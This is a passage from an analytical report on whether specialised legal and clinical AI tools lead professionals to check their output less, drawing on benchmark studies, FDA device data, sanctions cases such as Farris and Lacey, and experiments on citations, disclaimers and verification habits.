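The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw gave far too many yes answers, including 596 where the official answer was no. A lawyer can catch these errors by reading the statute Westlaw cites. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that existed, which a lawyer could not discover by checking the laws it listed. In a sample of 24 questions, half of its answers also changed when the researchers asked about three states at once instead of all 50.

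The researchers had an interest in STARA doing well, and they gave its score a correction that the commercial tools did not get. When they checked STARA's apparent mistakes, they found 135 laws that the government's lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. The same correction would still have left the commercial tools well below 92%. Even if Westlaw had found all 135 laws, its score would rise only to about 66%. For Lexis+ AI, which gave only 97 yes answers that the official answers marked as wrong, the limit is about 68%.

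STARA is the best evidence here that specialisation can work. Its designers built it to follow the structure of legal codes, including definitions and cross-references, and it beat general-purpose models with ordinary retrieval by a wide margin. However, it took days to complete the test, while vendors of the commercial products advertise surveys in minutes. A label such as "built for lawyers" fits all three products, so it does not distinguish between them.

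There seems to be no public independent error rate for the current versions of CoCounsel or Protégé on ordinary research questions. The advertising is no more cautious than before. Thomson Reuters' *ai legal research comparison for small law firms* invites readers to "cite with confidence, and defend every argument" with its "Fiduciary-Grade" AI. A firm could run its own test, but checking the output is laborious. Stanford HAI reports that, for this reason, Paul Weiss, a large law firm, spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product without producing hard figures.

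Premise 3 therefore held in 2024 for any lawyer who believed the advertisements, which implied an error rate near zero when the measured rates ranged from 17% to 33%. It's less certain how many lawyers believed them. Skitka's students thought their aid failed about three times as often as it did, and lawyers are used to discounting sales talk. Asking users to estimate these products' error rates in a survey would be an inexpensive way to find out.

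### Clinical assistants and general models

In medicine, the best recent evidence favours a specialised tool, but it measures doctors' opinions rather than errors. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026 and put them to OpenEvidence and three general models with web search (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). 149 US doctors then compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them.

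OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking. Judging by the published rates, doctors rated its answer more accurate than the general model's in about 41% of comparisons, less accurate in about 17%, and about equal in the rest. Its lead was smaller but still significant on questions from HealthBench, a public test unconnected with OpenEvidence.

The doctors were judging whether an answer seemed accurate, so a plausible error could easily have passed. They took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five scales, so few can have looked anything up. Length also affected their ratings. Every system, including the weakest, came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5, which did worst, had the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When two doctors rated the same pair on ease of checking,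 they agreed little more than chance would predict.

OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although the researchers have no affiliation with the company and planned the analysis in advance. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. About half of those had an OpenEvidence account. Doctors without an account also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, but by a smaller margin.

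Feng and colleagues discuss another recent study that found the opposite: general-purpose tools beat OpenEvidence and other specialised systems on several measures. Twelve doctors at one institution marked the answers against fixed criteria. The questions in that study came from an organisation's ChatGPT accounts, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions did better. Doctors may take different questions to different tools, and companies tune their products to the questions they get. If so, both results could be right, and a doctor who switches tools but asks the same questions may not get the advantage either study found.

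A specialised product may also run on older models than its general-purpose competitors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares four general models with Doctorina, a clinical assistant that asks patients about their symptoms. The tested version of Doctorina used OpenAI models from 2025, including o3 and GPT-5. The general models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which the researchers ran in August 2026. The company's additions have to make up for this gap before they bring any benefit, and the gap reopens each time a laboratory releases a better model. A lawyer or doctor who learned two years ago that a specialised tool was more accurate may be relying on an advantage it no longer has.

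### Penalties for accuracy claims

If sellers faced prompt penalties for false accuracy figures, users could reasonably trust the figures more.

In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. Among other things, it agreed to explain in its advertising what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

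That condition addresses the right problem, because the claim covers only "severe" errors, and most of a summary's errors could fall outside that category. Hospitals also had no practical way to test the claimed rate. By the statistical rule used earlier for lawyers' own records, a customer would have to check about 300,000 summaries in a row without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000.

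The US Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text. The company had developed the underlying model for academic writing, and a tool can be much less accurate on its customers' material than on the material its vendor tested. The commission's order bars Workado from making claims about accuracy without reliable evidence.

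Competitors can also sue. Magesh and colleagues point out that legal AI companies risk false advertising claims under the federal Lanham Act, particularly because they use "hallucination" in ways that customers may not expect. These remedies may make vendors more careful in future, but they don't help current buyers work out which figures are true.

### What clearance tests

The FDA sees data before a product goes on sale, but the data rarely show whether patients do better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the agency had authorised by December 2025.

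| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Radiology had 1,059 devices and only three registered trials.

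These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they would tend to miss trials run after clearance or abroad. Such a search could miss a trial like Sweden's MASAI. The researchers also didn't compare AI devices with other medical devices, for which good trials may be just as scarce.

A device without a registered trial may still have been tested. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a review of one specialty, found that 69% of devices had been tested on existing patient data and 9% in a formal clinical trial. The other 23% reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier device. Buyers may struggle to find out about a study even when there was one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the FDA's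 public documents described a study for only 53% of 691 devices. Six of those studies were randomised trials.

A good accuracy test would be more useful than a trial of patient outcomes for deciding how much to check. A radiologist who wants to know how closely to examine unmarked images needs the share of cancers that the software misses. But many tests use old images from a few hospitals, and the software may do worse on her patients. They also usually test the device without its users, and the mammography studies show that results can be very different when radiologists and software work together.

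*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among 950 devices after clearance. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, most often over errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for age, specialty and type of manufacturer.

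This suggests that the amount of testing behind a clearance matters, and that a user should check a new device more carefully in its first year. But the link may not be causal, since companies that test thoroughly may also build better products. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, so if users check a device less because the FDA has cleared it, they will take longer to find its faults, and its recall record will look better than it should.

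### Software that needs no clearance

Much of the software that advises doctors never goes through FDA review. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the agency explains in guidance it revised in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from the kind of medical information doctors normally discuss, such as test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

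A chatbot that answers doctors' questions and cites its sources can be designed to meet these conditions. The exemption then depends on the doctor being able to review the sources, whether or not she does.

The revision is also more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated such software as a device, partly because of automation bias, since people are more likely to follow one specific answer than to choose from a list. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Doctors will see fewer artificial lists of alternatives, but their checking becomes even more important.

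A tool still needs review even if it is widely used. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Epic, which makes the hospitals' record system, had supplied the model without FDA clearance. A nurse who saw it on her screen every day could easily have assumed that someone had tested it properly.

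### A private certificate that covers hallucinations

Most private AI certificates, such as the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers CoCounsel, are about how a company is run, not how often its product is wrong.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closer to what users need to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also insures against failures by AI agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. To meet the reliability requirements, a company must have safeguards against hallucinated output and have outside experts test for it at least every three months. Regular retesting matters because vendors keep changing the models inside their products.

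The standard leaves several problems from the legal tests unsolved. The result depends on how the testers define a hallucination, which questions they ask and whether they count false sentences or whole answers. A tool could do well on a retailer's customer-service questions and badly on tax law. The seal also looks the same whether the testers found one error in 50 answers or one in 5,000. That difference wouldn't matter to a sensible lawyer with the costs assumed earlier, who would skip her checks whenever the error rate was below 5.6%. But she would have to ask the vendor for the test report to find out whether it was.

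## Lawyers using legal research products

A law firm can learn from a test report how often a tool is wrong, but not how many of those errors its lawyers would fail to correct. Measuring that requires counting the errors in finished work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this, comparing a specialised legal tool with a general-purpose model.

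### A trial with law students

The specialised tool was Vincent AI, which the legal publisher vLex sold at the time. It retrieves legal sources, bases its answers on them and supplies ready-made prompts for common tasks. The general-purpose model was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering.

Second- and third-year law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments, including an email to a client, a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and a non-disclosure agreement. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the researchers divided the students at random into three groups. For each assignment, one group worked without AI, one used Vincent and one used o1-preview. The groups rotated, so every student did two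 assignments each way. Law professors marked the work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the students timed themselves.

Accounts of the trial differ on its size. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, and the legal technology blog LawNext both describe the 2025 preprint and give 127 students. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version.

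The table shows the preprint's results. The quality figures cover the four assignments where AI helped, and the time figures cover five of the six. The number of hallucinations without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release that quotes the preprint.

| Measure | No AI | Vincent | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | – | 8–15% higher | 10–28% higher |
| Time taken | – | 14–37% less | 12–28% less |
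| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Both tools saved time and improved the work, mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool helped with the non-disclosure agreement, and the evidence on whether they made the work more accurate was mixed. An earlier trial of GPT-4 by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had found large gains in speed but only slight gains in quality.

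Hallucinations were rare with either AI tool and without AI. If all 127 students completed every assignment, they handed in 254 pieces of work under each of the three conditions, with one hallucination for every 85 pieces with Vincent, one for every 64 without AI and one for every 23 with o1-preview. Students without AI produced four, so the count must include people's own mistakes about sources as well as the software's.

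These numbers are too small for fine distinctions. If the two tools were equally likely to leave a hallucination in the finished work, 14 hallucinations would split 3 to 11 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. The difference between o1-preview and no AI is weaker evidence (p = 0.12). Both calculations treat the hallucinations as independent, so if one student handed in several, the evidence is even weaker.

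vLex nonetheless announced that Vincent produced "even fewer than humans", on the strength of a difference of one. With only seven hallucinations between the two conditions, the true rate with Vincent could plausibly be anything from a ninth of the rate without AI to four times as high. The abstract of the published article makes the more modest claim that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

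### What the trial means for premise 4

These students handed in fewer hallucinations with Vincent than with o1-preview. If premise 4 were right that the loss from less checking exceeds the gain from fewer errors, they would have handed in more. The count reflects whatever checking they did or skipped, so it is evidence against premise 4, at least for these two tools.

The trial doesn't show whether the students checked Vincent less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that o1-preview's drafts contained 44 hallucinations and the students caught 33, leaving 11, while 3 remained in their work with Vincent. If Vincent's drafts contained 12, the students caught 9, the same three quarters. But if Vincent's drafts contained 6, they caught only half, and premise 1 could be true even though they ended up with fewer errors. The registration lists no measure of checking and doesn't include hallucinations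 among the planned outcomes. The researchers filed it in December 2024, a month after the trial ended.

The trial also can't separate the effect of specialisation from that of the underlying model. Vincent ran on GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, so the two tools differed in more than access to a legal database. Comparing Vincent with plain GPT-4o would have been a better test of specialisation.

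Practising lawyers may behave differently from students whose professors will mark their work. Each student used Vincent for only two assignments, so they had little time to become complacent. A lawyer who has used Westlaw daily for twenty years may trust its AI system from the start, and a trial of an unfamiliar product can't measure that trust.

Both tools are also old. OpenAI has since replaced o1-preview with much stronger models. Clio cites a benchmark on which 22% of answers from o3, a later reasoning model than o1-preview, had a major factual error, compared with 4.8% from GPT-5. If the number of errors a specialised tool avoids compared with a general model is now smaller, the break-even condition implies that a smaller drop in checking would cancel its advantage.

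The students who used o1-preview handed in work with more hallucinations but better analysis. A partner might reasonably prefer their work, but only if they check every citation before filing it. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, while OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money.

### An appeal drafted with CoCounsel

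In *United States v. Farris*, errors from a specialised tool did get through. John Farris had pleaded guilty and was appealing against an increase in his sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. The court had appointed a lawyer for him at public expense.

The lawyer told the Sixth Circuit that a staff member had uploaded lower-court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours in the same file, and used the same process for the reply brief. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

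The main brief contained three quotations that do not exist. It attributed one to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and the others to two of the court's own decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges searched other sources for similar wording and found none, so the lawyer had not simply misattributed real quotations. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a similar increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The court did set aside an increase in *Anthony*, where the defendant had admitted to being a director and supervisor, but it did so because of a point about counting that was irrelevant to Farris.

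All three sources were real, so the lawyer could have found the errors only by reading the sources. Checking the outcome of *Washington* would have been enough to reveal one of the worst errors. The lawyer admitted that he had not adequately reviewed and verified the draft. Six hours of work on a document can evidently include very little checking, and a timesheet would not show how much.

The opinion contains no evidence that the Westlaw name made the lawyer less careful. He told the court that he was not familiar with CoCounsel and had never used it in this way for an appeal. He might have been just as careless with ChatGPT. The case shows that a lawyer with 40 years' experience and no disciplinary record can file a specialised tool's errors, but it doesn't show that specialised tools make people check less.

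The court removed Farris's lawyer from the appeal and refused to pay him for it. It also referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris's new lawyer has to start the briefs again, so Farris must wait longer to learn whether his sentence will change.

### Three tools and two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the Central District of California (2025), nobody could tell which tool had produced the errors, unlike in *Farris*.

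A senior lawyer at the firm Ellis George was preparing for another trial when his team had to write a short extra brief. He used Google's Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool to help make an outline, then emailed it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI. They built the brief around it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The senior lawyer said afterwards that he did not know whether one of the tools had given him false information or he had made mistakes copying out his notes. Gemini may be the most likely source of the invented cases, since the other two tools draw on a legal database, but that is only a guess.

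The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief told the court that he had made sure every case he found on Westlaw was valid and supported his point, but had not looked up the cases in the outline. He said he had once worked at Ellis George, thought highly of its standards and believed that someone there had already checked those cases.

The lawyer therefore checked some citations in the same brief and not others, depending on where they came from. Premise 1 describes the same behaviour, with a product's label in place of a law firm's reputation. His account may be self-serving, because he gave it to a court that was considering sanctions, but he had no obvious reason to invent this difference.

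Training and office rules did not prevent the errors. The senior lawyer had encountered CoCounsel in a training session at his firm, and he knew he had an ethical duty to double-check sources. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel until they completed special training, but they received the AI's output in a colleague's email.

Even learning of specific errors did not lead the lawyers to check the rest of their brief. The retired judge handling the dispute told them he could not confirm two of their citations. They removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. One partner said he had been confident that the problem was most likely limited to what the judge had found. Similarly, the Berlin participants who had seen their aid miss faults watched for more missed faults but still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

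The judge struck out the briefs, refused the plaintiff's requests for documents and ordered the two firms to pay a total of $31,100. He wrote that the false citations had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order. He found the problem because he wanted to read the cases himself.

### Why a list of cases gives no error rate

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which opponents or judges had found errors in a lawyer's filing and AI was the known or suspected cause. Only 34 of the cases named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in 6, LexisNexis's in 3 and CoCounsel in 1. Some lawyers had used several tools, and the ChatGPT figure includes an app called Ghostwriter Legal that runs on it.

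We can't conclude from these cases that ChatGPT is three times as risky as Westlaw's tools, because they don't show how many lawyers used each tool without getting into trouble. The table gives two invented possibilities.

| Lawyers using ChatGPT | Lawyers using Westlaw's AI | Cases per 10,000 ChatGPT users | Cases per 10,000 Westlaw AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 6 | 1 |

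Westlaw's users are three times as likely as ChatGPT's to end up on the list with the first set of numbers, but ChatGPT's users are six times as likely with the second, even though the list is the same in both.

The 34 cases may not be typical of the other 80, where the tool is unknown. A lawyer facing sanctions might be more willing to name a respected legal product than a free chatbot. Also, if specialised tools misdescribe cases more often and invent them less often, a larger share of their errors will go unnoticed and never reach the list.

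A rate per user would not isolate the effect of the tool either. About 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's count were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. A lawyer who works alone has nobody to look over a brief, and may also be less likely to pay for a legal product. ChatGPT would then appear more often in the count even if it were as accurate as the legal products and its users checked as carefully as other lawyers in their position.

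### What the bar allows and what courts demand

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, reading those contracts herself and finding the summaries accurate, she may not need to read all the others.

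This makes sense because she has measured the tool's accuracy on the kind of work she wants it to do. The opinion is less convincing on tools designed for legal practice. It allows less checking of them "particularly" where a lawyer has experience with the tool, which leaves open whether the design alone is sometimes enough to justify less checking. But the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

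The opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct any errors before filing. The opinion therefore doesn't excuse the lawyer in *Farris*, though someone who remembered only its sentence about specialised tools might think it did.

The Sixth Circuit told lawyers to check every citation in court filings, whatever tool they use, and warned that they must understand the risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". It cited Opinion 512 and the study by Magesh and colleagues. The law firm Steptoe describes another case in which both sides filed citations that AI had invented. In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers for "blindly relying on technology" and barred two of them from cases in her district for two years. Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, also tells lawyers to verify any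 material before they submit it to a court.

In principle, then, a lawyer can check less during early research and check everything before filing, but material from early research ends up in filings. The outline in *Lacey* began as one lawyer's rough notes, and by the time it became a brief, each person who handled it assumed that someone else had checked it.

Sanctions can make checking worthwhile for a lawyer who would otherwise skip it, but only if she is likely enough to be caught. In the earlier example, a check took $25 of her time and found 90% of errors. Suppose that a false citation costs her $31,100, the amount in *Lacey*, if the court notices it, and nothing if it doesn't. If the court notices one false citation in ten, checking is worthwhile when more than 0.9% of the tool's citations are false. If it notices one in a hundred, checking is worthwhile only above 8.9%. Courts notice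 invented cases far more readily than misdescribed ones, so the threat of sanctions gives lawyers a strong reason to confirm that a case exists but a much weaker reason to read it.

### How often lawyers check

Lawyers' opinions of AI are easier to find than records of how they use it. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. It also describes a test in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents its user supplies. Even though the tool was working from a small set of relevant briefs, 66% of its answers had problems, including hallucinations and incorrect references to the documents. Results like these give lawyers good reason to be sceptical, but their scepticism doesn't show how often they check AI answers.

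Courts could collect better evidence. In *Farris* the judges, who already suspected the lawyer, ordered him to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether he had used AI and how he had checked the citations. If a court asked the same of the lawyers behind a random sample of briefs, and its staff looked up the citations, it could estimate how many lawyers use each kind of tool and how many errors they miss. To distinguish a tool that leaves false citations in 2% of briefs from one that leaves them in 4%, the court would need about 1,100 briefs written with each. It would still have to rely on lawyers' own accounts of their checking, unless the vendors also released records of which cited cases the lawyers had opened.

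## Whether citations, warnings and prompts restore checking

Vendors can argue that specialised tools make checking easier because each answer links to its sources. This has some merit, since the legal tools in the Vals AI test cited better authorities than ChatGPT did. But a lawyer still has to open the links, and seeing many citations may convince her that she doesn't need to.

### Cheaper checks and a look of authority

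These two effects of a citation can cancel out. In the earlier examples, a check costs the lawyer $25 and finds 90% of errors, and each error caught saves her $500. She should therefore check any tool that is wrong more than 5.6% of the time. If links cut the cost of a check to $5, the threshold falls to 1.1%. But if she also comes to believe, because of the links, that the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, a check seems to be worth only $4.50, so she skips it.

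In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
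|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 4.9 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 5.4 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 5.6 |

When answers came with only links to sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as vendors promise. But legal and clinical chatbots also explain their answers, and explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. When people got both links and explanations, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they got neither, and were more confident in doing so.

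The experiment also tested links under favourable conditions. All of them led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so someone who read them had a fair chance of noticing a wrong answer. Users have much less chance when a legal tool relies on a real case that doesn't apply, because the case may support the answer.

Researchers can isolate the effect of looking authoritative by attaching worthless citations to answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults rated search results on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. They trusted AI answers more when the answers had reference links, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

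Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Some answers had relevant citations, and others had ones picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it as much as five. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, perhaps because a web address on an unrelated subject is easier to spot than an invented reference on the right subject.

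Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that even random citations raised trust, but the comparison they report doesn't support this. It covers only answers whose random citations people had inspected, and those answers scored slightly lower for trust than answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance). Random citations may therefore raise trust only when people don't inspect them, though people who inspect citations may be more suspicious to begin with.

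### How often people look

Few people check, at least when little depends on it. Two experiments above recorded checking, but a third has better records. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to log every page that 199 people visited while they answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help.

| Study | What counted as a check | Share of answers checked | People who never checked |
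|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a cited source | 26% | 61% |
| Ding and colleagues | Holding the mouse over a citation | 10% | 58% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting any other website or AI tool | about 63% | 28% |

The lowest figure overstates how much people checked, because holding the mouse over a citation showed only its web address, which isn't enough to compare an answer with its source.

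The highest figure probably overstates ordinary checking. Participants earned a little extra for accuracy, had a web search button next to the chatbot and knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned that they had to install the extension. Being watched seems to increase checking a good deal. In Kim and colleagues' first study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the later online experiment.

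None of these people were lawyers or doctors at work, who have far more to lose.

In the browser records, the chatbot gave sources for its answers, but the pages it had linked to made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. People checked by running their own searches instead. That may be wise, since a source chosen by the chatbot isn't independent evidence, but the links can hardly have made checking easier for them.

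Opening a source often didn't help either. In the Theta experiment, people opened at least one source for 25% of the AI's wrong answers, and got 37% of those questions right. Even if all of those successes came from the sources, opening them helped people catch only about 9 errors in 100 (0.25 × 0.37), whereas the earlier legal example assumed that lawyers caught 72. People who opened no sources still answered correctly 24% of the time when the AI was wrong, so opening sources probably accounted for fewer than 9.

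Designers have tried to get more people to open a chatbot's sources by changing how it talks. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, compared a scientific-sounding health chatbot with a friendly one. They had expected the scientific style to discourage people from opening sources, which would be a problem for specialised tools that sound like experts. They conclude that style is a promising way to influence how often people open sources, but they tested only 57 people on one topic, coffee and heart health.

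### When a search is one click away

Yazan and colleagues tested whether access to a search engine is enough to make people check the answers of a chatbot that was wrong on three of six questions. Checking was mostly a habit. Counting only checks on ordinary websites, not AI tools, 82 people checked all six answers, 63 checked none and 54 checked only some.

More people seem to think they check selectively than actually do. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. The logs show about half that many varying their behaviour. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is another reason to prefer logs to questionnaires.

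Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. The researchers treat this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who has just caught a chatbot making three mistakes may well report less trust in chatbots, so some of the link could come from checking lowering trust.

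Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate, which is understandable because the researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree and had the chatbot give the most common wrong answer. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many pages list it as the first. A person who checked the chatbot's answer of "elephants" with a quick search could easily find a page with the same wrong answer. Lawyers can be misled in the same way when several websites repeat an outdated rule.

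Yazan and colleagues' analysis gives little support for their suggestion to consult other AI tools. People who did so got more answers right, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. People who ask a second AI may simply be better at this task.

People who were more familiar with chatbots did not check more, but they chose the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, seemingly because they knew more about AI. An enthusiastic tone may make errors harder to catch. People agreed with more wrong answers from a chatbot that used emojis and called each question "amazing" than from a neutral one, although they checked both about as much.

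### Warnings and highlighted doubts

The simplest measure is a notice that the tool can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students made diagnoses with ChatGPT's help. Students who saw ChatGPT's standard notice followed its advice to about the same extent as students who saw no notice. The experiment measured whether students followed the advice, so it can't show whether the notice made any of them look something up.

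Moving a notice around the page doesn't seem to help much either, though the evidence is weak. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice that had a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. But they rated this influence at 3.12 out of 5 even without a disclaimer, and at most 3.40 with one, so the question can't have been a good measure of the disclaimer's influence.

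Todkar also concludes that people have learned to ignore banners on AI content, based on almost identical averages of 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 without a disclaimer. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted it more. If that reaction is common, a warning could increase trust the way a certification seal might.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate measures. Their 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered once on their own and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design. The first group got plain advice. The second got the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, and the third got advice with uncertain words highlighted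 in red or pink. The fourth got an argument that left out the answer, so people had to work it out.

A good intervention should make people reject bad advice without rejecting good advice. The researchers divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting and hidden answers made people reject more bad advice on those questions, but they seem to have rejected more good advice as well. None of the three interventions significantly improved the final answers on either task.

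The disclaimer's success is hard to apply to checking, because Bo and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that people couldn't solve by looking something up, so a reminder to "verify this information" could only make them think again. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears under every answer, and each participant saw this one only four times.

Li and Aral highlighted the passages that an AI system was unsure about and, for some people, also the passages it was confident about. Both versions lowered trust in the answer, and people who saw highlighting spent less time on the answer than people who didn't. Those who saw highlighting resemble Carla, the lawyer who deleted a quotation without looking it up.

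The same experiment included a message that should have had the opposite effect. Some people read Google's explanation of its AI search results, a vendor's claim that the system uses high-quality web results to reduce hallucinations. On average it had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. As in the experiment on bacterial infestations, reassurance seems to affect beginners most.

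### Planted errors

Airport security uses a more demanding safeguard. Software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. The screener then learns that the threat was fake and whether they caught it. Police departments can use a similar safeguard in Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports from body camera audio. They can have it insert obviously wrong sentences, which the officer must remove before filing the report.

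Unlike the other safeguards discussed here, planted errors let an employer estimate how many real errors a checker misses. Suppose a law firm plants 20 errors in a lawyer's AI drafts over a year and she finds 12, or 60%. She also corrects 9 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 9 are 60% of the real errors, so the drafts contained about 15 and she missed 6.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones. An officer can spot an absurd sentence by skimming the report, without comparing any facts with the recording, so removing every such sentence shows his supervisor only that he read the report. In the legal example, the firm would learn little from planting invented cases about whether the lawyer catches misdescribed ones. Planting them could also train the lawyer to look for the wrong kind of error, as happened in Berlin.

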